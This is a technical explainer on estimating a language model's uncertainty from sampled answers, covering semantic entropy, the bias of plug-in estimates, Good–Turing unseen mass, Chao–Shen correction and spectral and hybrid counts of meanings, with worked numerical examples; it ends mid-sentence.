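# Closed-set and open-set uncertainty estimation: accounting for plausible answers a language model never sampled

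## How sampled answers become an uncertainty score

Uncertainty estimation gives a large language model's answer a number that indicates how likely the answer is to be wrong. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and a common way to measure uncertainty is to run the question several times and see how much the answers disagree. Most such scores are closed-set estimates, which assign all the probability to the meanings that appeared in the sample. An open-set estimate reserves some probability for meanings the model could have given but did not give in that sample.

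### Why one question goes to the model many times

A model that has learned the capital of France will answer Paris on every run, while a model that hasn't may answer Naples, then Rome, then Berlin. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why disagreement between runs points to error. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post by OATML, a machine learning group at the University of Oxford, calls answers that a model makes up arbitrarily "confabulations" and suggests testing for them by asking again with a different random seed to see whether the answer changes. This test cannot detect confident errors, because the model gives the same false answer every time.

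Comparing answers as strings of text works poorly because a model can say the same thing in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The Shannon entropy of these three strings, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects that the model nearly always names the same city. A meaning class is a group of answers that say the same thing in different words, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over meaning classes.

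Computing semantic entropy begins with sampling answers, usually ten. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, attribute this number to the computation needed to generate and classify text repeatedly, and OATML considers about five plenty. Sampling needs some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution over tokens, making unlikely ones more common. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, while Kossen and colleagues sampled at 1. Because temperature changes the distribution itself, semantic entropy depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, and a meaning that is rare at one temperature may be fairly common at another.

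An entailment judge, a model that decides whether one answer implies another, then groups the answers by comparing them in pairs. Two answers share a class only if each implies the other. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a language-understanding model much smaller than the one being tested, and attached the question to each answer before comparing, because an answer such as "Paris" is not a claim on its own. To check the judge, they labelled 300 generations by hand and found it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. Grouping errors carry over into every figure computed from the classes.

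### The version with token probabilities

The probability of an answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The probability of a meaning class $c$ is the sum over all the answers that belong to it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x).$$

Semantic entropy is then

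$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x),$$

where the sum runs over every meaning class the model could produce. It equals zero when a single class has all the probability, and $\log K$ when $K$ classes are equally likely.

Nobody can compute that sum directly, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Kuhn and colleagues approximated it by averaging $-\log p(C_i \mid x)$ over the classes in the sample, with equal weights. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) objected that this average is valid only if meaning classes can be sampled directly, whereas a model generates word sequences. They instead estimated the class probabilities and computed the entropy from those, which worked better in their experiments. Farquhar and colleagues also revised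 the estimator, in their 2024 paper in *Nature*. According to OATML, the revised version weights each log-probability in proportion to the probability itself and divides by the sum of the weights, which gave much better results than equal weighting.

Both McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, and Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, write out the division class by class. For observed classes $C_1, \dots, C_m$, with the inner sums taken over the sampled answers only,

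$$\tilde p(C_k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)}, \qquad SE(x) \approx -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \tilde p(C_k \mid x)\,\log \tilde p(C_k \mid x).$$

The closed-set assumption enters through the denominator. If the sampled answers in four observed classes have total probabilities of 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08, the sum is 0.80. Dividing each class's total by 0.80 gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to one and leave out the remaining 0.20. Some of that 0.20 may belong to other wordings of the four meanings already found rather than to new meanings, but the formula discards it either way. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues criticize entropy scores in general for taking account of the sampled answers but neglecting the probability of everything else.

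### The version with frequencies alone

Many commercial services return only the text of an answer and hide the token probabilities and the model's internal activations. This is called black-box access, while white-box access includes token probabilities or internal states. According to *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), someone monitoring a black-box system usually has a budget for a few answers per question.

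Under black-box access the share of answers in a class stands in for its probability. If $n_k$ of the $n$ answers fall in class $C_k$, then

$$\hat p_k = \frac{n_k}{n}, \qquad \hat H = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \hat p_k \log \hat p_k.$$

This is called discrete semantic entropy. Statisticians call it the plug-in estimate because it plugs sample frequencies into the entropy formula as though they were the true probabilities. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as the form of semantic entropy for closed-source models.

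Suppose someone asks a model what year an event took place and samples ten answers, which fall into four meaning classes. The years are invented.

| Answer | Count | Frequency | Contribution to entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1848 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1846 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 1851 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The plug-in entropy is 1.09 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). Rescaling is harder to notice in this version because it is just division by $n$. The four counts sum to ten, so the four frequencies sum to one, and no probability is left for a fifth year.

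How much that matters depends on what the model would have said on further runs. Suppose the true probabilities of the four years are 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08, as in the earlier example. The unseen mass, which is the total probability of the meaning classes absent from the sample, is then 0.20, and coverage, which is one minus the unseen mass, is 0.80. Ten draws would miss all of that 0.20 about one time in nine. The true semantic entropy is 1.37 nats if the unseen mass all belongs to one further year, and 1.65 nats if four further years share it equally. An entropy estimate therefore needs some idea of how many classes share the unseen mass, as well as how large it is. The total number of classes the model could produce, seen and unseen, is called the number of meanings or, in many papers, the semantic alphabet size.

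### Why the plug-in estimate is too low on average

The plug-in estimate of entropy tends to be too low even when every class has appeared. *Empirical Estimation of Information Measures*, a guide to the statistical literature, reports that the average plug-in entropy is below the true entropy at any sample size, unless the source always produces the same symbol. Chance pushes the observed frequencies above or below the true ones, and because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, the errors that lower the estimate outweigh those that raise it.

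Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, derive the approximate size of the shortfall. Write $p_k$ for the true probability of class $k$ among $K$ classes. The plug-in estimate splits exactly into two parts:

$$\hat H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat p_k \log p_k \;-\; D(\hat p \,\|\, p).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is never negative. Averaged over many samples, each frequency $\hat p_k$ equals $p_k$, so the sum on the left averages to the true entropy and the divergence pulls the result below it. For small deviations the divergence is close to $\sum_k (\hat p_k - p_k)^2 / 2p_k$. The variance of a frequency is $p_k(1-p_k)/n$, so each class adds about $(1-p_k)/2n$ on average, and the $K$ classes together add $(K-1)/2n$. Hence

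$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{K-1}{2n}.$$

When a model's answers have two equally likely meanings, the true entropy is 0.693 nats. With ten sampled answers, the plug-in estimate averages 0.640 over all possible splits. The shortfall of 0.053 is close to the 0.05 that the formula predicts. Only two of the 1,024 possible samples miss a meaning, so almost all the shortfall comes from uneven splits, such as seven to three, which make the two meanings look unequally likely.

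For the ten answers about the year, setting $K$ to four gives a bias of −0.15 and a corrected entropy of 1.24 nats. But four is only the number of classes that appeared in the sample. If the model could produce twelve different years, the correction would be 0.55 and the corrected entropy 1.64. Removing the bias therefore requires knowing $K$, which includes the classes that were never sampled.

The approximation also assumes that the sample is large compared with the number of classes. Arora and colleagues warn that the plug-in estimate becomes quite unreliable when the classes far outnumber the samples. McCabe and colleagues expect ten answers to miss at least one class even when there are as few as five, under a simple Zipf model in which a few meanings are common and the rest progressively rarer. The bias is an average, so the plug-in estimate can still be above the true value on a particular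 question.

McCabe and colleagues also measured the problem on real models. A language model's true semantic entropy is unknown, so they used the token-probability version with 100 answers per question as a stand-in. The plug-in estimate from ten answers was lower than this on average. Its mean squared error ranged from 0.09 to 0.68 across five models on HotpotQA, where each question has one accepted answer, and from 1.64 to 2.04 on BioASQ, a biomedical set with 1 to 15 accepted answers per question. The stand-in rescales probabilities over the observed classes, so it can also be too low when 100 answers leave out some meanings. The plug-in estimate's true error would then be larger than these figures.

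### What "unseen" can mean

Suppose the model in the example gives the year 1849 a probability of 0.05. Ten draws will miss 1849 about 60% of the time, and fifty draws will miss it about 8% of the time. In these cases, the answer is missing only because the sample is small. Aichberger and colleagues point out that ordinary sampling can miss likely answers in this way, particularly when reaching them requires a less likely token. Statistical corrections such as Good–Turing estimation are designed for this situation. Good–Turing infers the probability mass of unseen meaning classes from the number of singletons, the classes that appear exactly once in the sample.

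Now suppose the model gives 1874 a probability of one in a hundred thousand. A thousand draws would include it about 1% of the time. We therefore learn almost nothing about the sample from its absence, and a perfectly accurate estimate of the unseen mass would barely change because of it. The sampling settings can also make such an answer impossible. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, following earlier work, sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step, then cut that list to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. An answer that needs a discarded token will never appear under those settings, no matter how many samples they draw.

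An estimate of unseen mass describes what the model would say next. It contains no information about which answer is correct, since that depends on when the event took place. More sampling will probably find the true year if it is 1849, but will mostly produce more copies of 1847 if it is 1874, and the estimate doesn't distinguish these cases. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) shows a mathematics question on which a small model's sampled answers agree on a wrong result, so semantic uncertainty is low. Reserving a little probability for other answers would hardly change that score, and a low score would accurately describe the model's behaviour.

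*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) covers open-set recognition, in which a classifier receives inputs from classes absent from its training data. When a language model's answers are sampled, "open-set" refers to meanings absent from the few sampled answers, whether or not they were in the model's training data.

### Testing a score with AUROC

Uncertainty has no ground truth to compare a score with, as Liang and colleagues note, so researchers mostly test whether the score predicts errors. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A score unrelated to correctness gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. (Kuhn and colleagues print this definition with right and wrong swapped.)

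Researchers usually mark a separate answer right or wrong, rather than one of the ten. McCabe and colleagues, for example, computed the score from answers drawn at temperature 1 and marked a "best guess" drawn at 0.1. Papers also use different marking rules. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference passed a threshold, whereas Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues had a second language model compare the answer with the reference. AUROC figures from papers with different marking rules are not strictly comparable.

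In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Just counting the distinct meanings among ten answers reached 0.79 and 0.66. The count does well because the model's answers disagreed more on questions it got wrong. On TriviaQA, it gave an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for those questions and 1.89 for the ones it got right.

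AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores are entropy estimates, with two wrong answers at 1.09 and 0.33 and two right ones at 0.50 and 0. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every estimate leaves it at 0.75. An estimator can therefore give values that are far too low for every question and still rank the questions perfectly. A correction that brings the estimates closer to the truth on average can also make the ranking worse, if it changes some scores more than others for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is wrong.

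Pan and colleagues' estimator counted meanings more accurately than the plain count of observed classes, but this did not always give it a higher AUROC than uncorrected plug-in entropy. At ten answers per question, its count was off by 3.01 on average, compared with 3.65 for the plain count, using the count from 100 answers as the reference. Yet plug-in entropy had the higher average AUROC on four question sets, 0.705 compared with 0.694. At five answers per question, their estimator had the higher average, 0.694 compared with 0.671.

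## Statistical methods for estimating what a sample has missed

Ecologists have long needed to estimate how many of the species in an area a field survey missed. Ronald Fisher, Steven Corbet and C. B. Williams worked on this question in 1943. In 1976, Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted asked how many words Shakespeare knew. They treated each distinct word as a species, his complete works as the sample, and the words he knew but never used as the unseen species. Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, cite both as classical cases of the same statistical problem. For a language model, each sampled answer corresponds to an animal and each meaning class to a species.

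### Estimating the unseen mass from singletons

The standard estimate of unseen mass comes from codebreaking. According to McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, Alan Turing developed it during the Second World War while working on Enigma, the German navy's encryption device. Part of each Enigma key was a three-letter sequence that someone picked from a book listing all such sequences in random order. People tended to reuse entries, such as the one at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to know the probability that the current, unknown entry was one he had already seen, which is called the coverage of his sample. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

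One way to derive the estimate is to leave out one answer at a time. Set aside one of the ten answers and check whether its meaning appears among the other nine. If it doesn't, then a draw made after those nine would have produced a new meaning. Repeat this for each of the ten answers, and the share that turn out to be new estimates the chance that the next answer will be new. That chance is the unseen mass. A left-out answer is new exactly when its class is a singleton, so with $f_1$ singletons among $n$ answers,

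$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}, \qquad \hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $\hat M$ is the estimated unseen mass and $\hat C$ the estimated coverage. In the sample of ten years, 1847 came up six times, 1848 twice, and 1846 and 1851 once each. Leaving out 1846 or 1851 makes that year new, while leaving out any of the other eight answers does not. The estimated unseen mass is therefore 0.2 and the estimated coverage 0.8. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a singleton count on the facts in a model's training data, which is a different application.

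The derivation also explains why the estimate is slightly too high on average. Each check compares one answer with nine others, so the average describes the unseen mass after nine draws, and a tenth draw can only reduce it. If class $k$ has probability $p_k$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat M] = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[M] = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n}.$$

The difference is $\sum_k p_k^2(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. McAllester and Schapire show that this equals the expected total probability of the singleton classes divided by $n$. A total probability cannot exceed 1, so the bias is at most $1/n$, or 0.1 for ten answers. It is often much smaller. If we use the true probabilities from the earlier example and assign the remaining 0.20 to one further year, the unseen mass averages 0.120 over all possible samples of ten, and the estimate averages 0.137.

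McAllester and Schapire give a version that also uses the number of classes seen twice to subtract an estimate of the bias. This would lower the estimate for the ten years from 0.2 to 0.178 and the largest possible bias from 0.1 to 0.022. They do not consider this a significant improvement, because the random variation in such estimates seems to be large compared with the bias removed.

Good–Turing requires only a rule for whether a left-out answer counts as already seen, and that rule can use similarity instead of identity. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimate to items with a distance between them, counting an item as seen if it is close enough to another in the sample. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studies a related quantity, the probability that a new item resembles one seen exactly $k$ times, where $k \geq 1$. The worst-case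 error of the leave-one-out estimate has the same order of magnitude as in the ordinary case, even when an item resembles several others that do not resemble each other. This is encouraging for answers that overlap in meaning but cannot be sorted into separate classes, although Yi's theorem does not cover the unseen mass itself.

### How accurate the estimate is with ten answers

An estimate with little bias can still be far off on any one sample. McAllester and Schapire proved the first error bounds they knew of for Good–Turing. One of them states that, whatever the distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

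$$M \le \frac{f_1}{n} + (2\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With ten answers and 95% confidence, the added term is 2.9. The unseen mass is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about it.

McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, later proved tighter bounds on how far the unseen mass strays from its own average. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) combines their results into a bound on the error in both directions:

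$$\left|M - \frac{f_1}{n}\right| \le \frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With ten answers and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 1.70. Of this, 0.10 allows for bias, about 0.66 for variation in the unseen mass from one sample to the next, and about 0.94 for variation in the number of singletons. The total first drops below 1 at 28 answers and reaches 0.1 at about 2,600.

The allowance for singletons is large because changing one answer can add or remove two of them. If the model had answered 1846 a second time instead of 1851, the sample would have no singletons, and the estimated unseen mass would be 0 rather than 0.2.

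These bounds hold for every distribution and with high confidence, so typical errors are smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of Good–Turing between $0.608/n$ and $0.617/n$, regardless of the number of classes. For ten answers, this gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.25, though only as a rough guide, because the result describes large samples. The same paper shows that no estimator can guarantee a mean squared error below $1/(4n)$, which for ten answers is a root-mean-square error of about 0.16. A better formula could improve on Good–Turing somewhat, but most of the inaccuracy comes from having so few answers.

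In the example with five possible years, the Good–Turing estimate has a root-mean-square error of 0.17, larger than the average unseen mass of 0.12. Across samples, the estimate and the true unseen mass are negatively correlated (about −0.53), because seeing a rare year once adds a singleton, which raises the estimate, and lowers the true unseen mass. Good–Turing can help separate questions on which the model has many possible answers from questions on which it has few, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular sample of ten missed more or less than usual.

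All of these results concern absolute error, the difference between the estimate and the truth. Relative error is harder to control. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator's ratio to the true unseen mass approaches one for every distribution, even as the sample grows indefinitely. In practice, with ten answers, the smallest Good–Turing estimate above zero is 0.1, so the method cannot distinguish an unseen mass of one in a hundred from one in a million.

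### From unseen mass to entropy

The Chao–Shen estimator, which Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen published in 2003, uses estimated coverage to correct the entropy. It starts by shrinking the observed frequencies, which add up to one even when the sample has missed something. Multiplying every frequency by the estimated coverage fixes the total:

$$q_k = \hat C\,\hat p_k.$$

For the ten years, this turns 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 into 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08, and leaves 0.20 for other answers.

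Shrinking alone does not help the entropy. The terms $-q_k \log q_k$ for the four years add up to 1.05 nats, slightly below the plug-in estimate of 1.09, because the 0.20 set aside contributes nothing. Chao and Shen make up for the missing terms by giving more weight to the classes that did appear. A class with probability $q$ appears in a sample of $n$ with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. If that chance is one half, the class contributes to the sum in only half of all samples, so counting it double whenever it appears gives the right average. Statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting. The full estimator is

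$$\hat H_{CS} = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{q_k \log q_k}{1-(1-q_k)^n}.$$

| Answer | Frequency | Shrunk by 0.8 | Entropy term (nats) | Chance of appearing in ten draws | Weighted term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.352 | 0.999 | 0.353 |
| 1848 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.293 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| 1846 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |
| 1851 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.566 | 0.357 |

The weighted terms add up to 1.42 nats. Most of the increase comes from the two singletons. Each has a 57% chance of appearing in ten draws, so it gets a weight of 1.77 to account for similarly rare years that the sample missed. The weight on 1847 stays close to 1, because ten draws would almost never miss it.

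Both steps are necessary. Arora and colleagues point out that Horvitz–Thompson weighting alone doesn't correct for an underestimated number of classes, because it uses the raw frequencies. When some classes are missing, those frequencies are too high on average, so the weights are too small.

The weighting would give exactly the right average if $q_k$ were the true probability, but $q_k$ depends on the singleton count, so the errors described above carry over into the entropy estimate. McCabe and Huang simulated samples of ten from 72 distributions and separated each estimator's error into bias and variance. When there were more classes than samples, the estimators with the lowest bias, such as Chao–Shen, tended to have the highest variance, while the plug-in estimate had high bias and low variance.

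Chao–Shen also requires independent draws. Answers that a model generates separately from the same prompt with the same settings meet this condition. *An improved estimator of Shannon entropy with applications to systems with memory* (2022) modifies the method for sequences in which each symbol depends on earlier ones.

### Why the number of classes is harder to estimate than their total probability

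The true entropy depends on how many classes share the unseen 0.20 of probability. It was 1.37 nats with one further year and 1.65 with four, and it would be 2.75 with a thousand equally likely answers and 4.13 with a million. The ten sampled answers cannot distinguish these cases, because the probability of drawing six of one year, two of another and one each of two more depends only on the probabilities of those four years, not on how the remaining 0.20 is divided.

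Even a very small unseen mass can contain a large number of classes. Take the model with five possible years and add a thousand new answers, each with a probability of one in a hundred thousand, scaling the five years down slightly to make room. Ten draws would include none of the new answers about 90% of the time. The three quantities one might want to estimate respond very differently to this change:

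- The probability outside the original five years rises from zero to 0.01.
- The entropy rises from 1.37 to 1.48 nats.
- The number of classes rises from 5 to 1,005.

An estimate of the unseen mass can be nearly right without accounting for the new answers, but an estimate of the number of classes has to account for them. More samples would not solve this problem in general, because there could always be still rarer classes. Wu and Yang therefore note that estimating the number of classes to any given accuracy is impossible without a further assumption. The usual assumption is that every class has a probability of at least $1/K$, which also means there are at most $K$ classes.

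Under this assumption, Wu and Yang worked out how many samples the task needs. To estimate the number of classes to within $\epsilon K$, with at most a 10% chance of failure, the required sample size is proportional to

$$\frac{K}{\log K}\,\log^2\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

With many more than $K \log K$ samples, every class has probably appeared, so counting the observed classes gives the right answer. With fewer samples than that but still many more than $K/\log K$, this count is far too low, but better estimators can still recover the number of classes. With fewer than about $K/\log K$ samples, no estimator becomes reliable as $K$ grows.

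Wu and Yang prove this limit by constructing two sets of distributions that have different numbers of classes but produce almost the same samples. The expected number of classes seen once, twice or three times depends on averages of powers of the class probabilities. They match these averages up to a power of roughly $\log K$, while giving the two sets different numbers of classes with zero probability. It is then almost impossible to tell from the counts alone which set produced them.

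McCabe and Huang apply the limit to ten answers. The largest $K$ for which $K/\log K$ is below ten is 35, and they describe estimating the number of classes as risky above that value. The theorem omits a constant factor and concerns large $K$, so 35 is a rule of thumb. An estimate from ten answers can still be badly wrong with fewer than 35 classes.

Entropy lies between the other two quantities. A rare class adds little to it, but enough rare classes together can add any amount. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) describes a theorem by András Antos and Ioannis Kontoyiannis for cases where the number of classes may be infinite. For any estimator and any proposed rate, there is a distribution with finite entropy for which the error shrinks more slowly than that rate. By contrast, when Good–Turing is used to estimate the unseen mass, its worst-case squared error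 across all distributions falls in proportion to $1/n$.

### Why every entropy estimator has some bias

No formula can remove the bias from an entropy estimate in all cases, a result that McCabe and Huang credit to Paninski. Two classes are enough to see why. If a model gives one answer with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$, the chance that the first appears $j$ times in $n$ draws is

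$$\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

This is a polynomial in $p$ of degree $n$. An estimator assigns a number to each possible $j$, and its average is the sum of those numbers multiplied by their chances. Any estimator's average is therefore also a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$. The true entropy, $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, becomes infinitely steep as $p$ approaches zero, which no polynomial does, so the average may match the entropy at some values of $p$ but not at all of them. Paninski finds estimators with a small worst-case bias by looking for the polynomial that follows the entropy curve most closely.

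*On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* (Grassberger, 2021) gives an apparent exception, an estimator with no bias and finite variance, but the bias disappears only when a parameter for each class equals $(1-p_k)/p_k$. Setting these parameters correctly requires the true probabilities, which could be used to calculate the entropy directly.

Grassberger's tests on two coins show that the parameters can be easy or hard to set. For a fair coin, the right value is 1 for both sides, which is also the value in an estimator he had published earlier. From three flips, that estimator averaged 0.99995 bits and the plug-in estimate averaged 0.689, compared with a true entropy of 1 bit. For a coin with probabilities of three quarters and one quarter, removing the bias requires a value of 3 for the less likely side. That value worked well with samples of two flips. With samples of a hundred, the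 variance became unmanageable once he raised the parameter above 1.4, so reducing bias further can make an individual estimate worse.

### When every answer is a singleton, and when none is

If all ten answers have different meanings, then $f_1 = n$, and Good–Turing gives an unseen mass of 1 and a coverage of 0, as if the ten observed meanings had no probability. McAllester and Schapire note that when every word in a large sample occurs only once, the total probability of those words is almost certainly near zero. Ten answers are far too few for that conclusion. A model that chooses uniformly among 50 meanings gives ten different answers 38% of the time, and its unseen mass is then 0.8.

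The entropy estimate fails when coverage is zero, because every $q_k$ is zero and each term of the Chao–Shen sum becomes $0 \log 0 / 0$, which McCabe and Huang identify as a weakness of the estimator. Taking a limit doesn't help, because the sum approaches $\log(n/\hat C)$, which grows without bound as coverage approaches zero. Replacing zero coverage with a small positive number avoids the error, but the estimate then depends on the number chosen. A coverage of 0.1 gives 4.82 nats and a coverage of 0.05 gives 5.42, compared with a plug-in estimate of 2.30. The sample gives no basis for choosing among these values, since ten different answers could easily come from fifty equally likely meanings, with an entropy of 3.91 nats, or from a million, with an entropy of 13.8.

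When a sample contains no singletons, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass is zero. The shrinking step then leaves the frequencies unchanged, and any correction to the entropy comes from the weights alone. If the model had answered 1847 six times, 1848 twice and 1846 twice, the Chao–Shen estimate would be 1.03 nats and the plug-in estimate 0.95. The sample with two singletons differs by only one answer, but its Chao–Shen estimate is 1.42.

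In the extreme case, all ten answers are identical. The singleton count is then zero and provides no correction, so Chao–Shen assigns the only observed class a frequency of 1 and gives an entropy of zero, as the plug-in estimate does. The true unseen mass may still be substantial. A model that gives some other answer a quarter of the time will produce its usual answer every time in about 6% of samples of ten. For a model that gives another answer a tenth of the time, the figure is about 35%.

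## Estimating how many meanings a model could give

The Chao–Shen correction uses only singletons to account for unseen answers, so it fails when all ten answers differ and has no effect when all ten agree. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, McCabe and colleagues tried to fix both problems. They first estimate the number of meanings from the class counts and the similarity between answers, then use that number to correct the entropy.

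### The count-based estimate

Write $k$ for the number of classes in the sample and $K$ for the number the model could produce. McCabe and colleagues define coverage as $k/K$, the fraction of possible classes that appeared. They set this equal to the Good–Turing estimate of coverage, $1 - f_1/n$, and solve for $K$:

$$\hat K_{GT} = \frac{k}{1 - f_1/n} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}.$$

The sample of ten years has four classes and two singletons, so the estimate is $4 \times 10/(10-2) = 5$, one more distinct year than the sample contains. A single answer can change the estimate a lot. If the model had given 1846 a second time instead of 1851, the sample would have three classes and no singletons, and the estimate would be 3. The largest estimate possible from ten answers is 45, which occurs when two answers agree and the other eight are all different. If all ten differ, the denominator is zero and the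 estimate is undefined.

The formula's definition of coverage is a weak point. It uses $k/K$, the share of *classes* observed, whereas Good–Turing estimates the share of *probability* that belongs to those classes. McCabe and Huang use the probability definition in their later paper. Dividing the true coverage by $k$ gives the average probability of an observed class, while the average over all classes is $1/K$. The formula therefore recovers $K$ only when these two averages are equal. This holds exactly when all classes are equally likely. Otherwise, sampling tends to pick up the common classes first, so the observed classes are likelier than average and the estimate tends to be too low.

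Suppose the model could produce eight years, and the four unseen ones share a probability of 0.20. The four observed years then cover 80% of the probability but are only half of the classes. Even with the exact coverage, the estimate would be $4/0.8 = 5$. If the eight years were equally likely, the four observed ones would have a total probability of 0.5, and $4/0.5$ would give the correct answer of 8.

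### The spectral estimate

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) estimates the number of meanings in another way, to avoid having to decide yes or no whether two answers mean the same thing. One of its examples asks which city had Zeus as its patron god. The answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither equivalent nor completely different. An entailment judge can also be inconsistent, matching answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

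Their method treats each answer as a point in a network. The link between answers $i$ and $j$ has a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, the average of the judge's probabilities that $i$ implies $j$ and that $j$ implies $i$. Let $W$ be the table of all these weights and $D$ a diagonal table containing each answer's total weight. The normalized graph Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, describe how the network divides into groups. If every weight is 0 or 1, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups. With intermediate weights there is usually only one zero, but loosely connected groups produce further eigenvalues close to zero. Lin and colleagues count each eigenvalue according to how far below 1 it lies:

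$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_i).$$

This is the spectral count of meanings. As long as no eigenvalue is above 1, it has a simpler form:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_{ii}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}.$$

If the judge assigns probability 1 to each answer implying itself, $w_{ii}$ is 1, and each answer contributes one divided by its total similarity to the whole sample, including itself. If the judge outputs only 0 or 1, each of the six 1847 answers contributes one sixth, so together they count as one meaning. The two 1848 answers contribute one half each, and the two singletons contribute one each, for a total of 4.

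If the judge gives a score of 0.1 to pairs of answers that name different years, the spectral count falls to 2.70, below the number of years that appeared. If the judge instead gives 0 to those pairs but only 0.9 to differently worded answers that name the same year, the count rises to 4.14. Neither change depends on years the model did not mention. *Position* (2026), which treats uncertainty scores as a form of clustering, accordingly interprets the spectral count as a continuous estimate of the number of meanings in the sample. Pan and colleagues also note that spectral quantities alone are not designed to count meanings accurately.

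Lin and colleagues illustrate the spectral count with two trivia questions, using ten answers to each. When the model was asked which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, its answers had two or three different meanings among them, and the count was slightly above 2. Its answers varied more when it was asked what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier, and the count was almost 6.

### The hybrid rule and the entropy correction

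McCabe and colleagues combine the two estimates by taking the larger one, except when every answer is a singleton:

$$\hat K_{H} = \begin{cases} U & \text{if } f_1 = n, \\ \max(\hat K_{GT},\, U) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The count-based estimate is never below the number of classes observed, so the maximum of the two estimates can't be either, even when the spectral count is. For the ten years, the hybrid estimate is 5 in all three cases above. The spectral count would exceed 5 only if the judge gave scores of about 0.5 or less to pairs of answers that name the same year.

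The exception for all-singleton samples avoids division by zero, but it caps the hybrid estimate at the number of answers, because the spectral count has $n$ terms, none above 1. Ten answers with different meanings therefore get an estimate of at most 10, which leaves no room for an unseen meaning. If two of those answers had shared a meaning, the estimate would have been 45. The hybrid estimate thus drops sharply when no two answers agree, which is when there is the most reason to expect further meanings.

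For the entropy, McCabe and colleagues keep the Chao–Shen formula but replace its Good–Turing coverage with $k/\hat K_H$:

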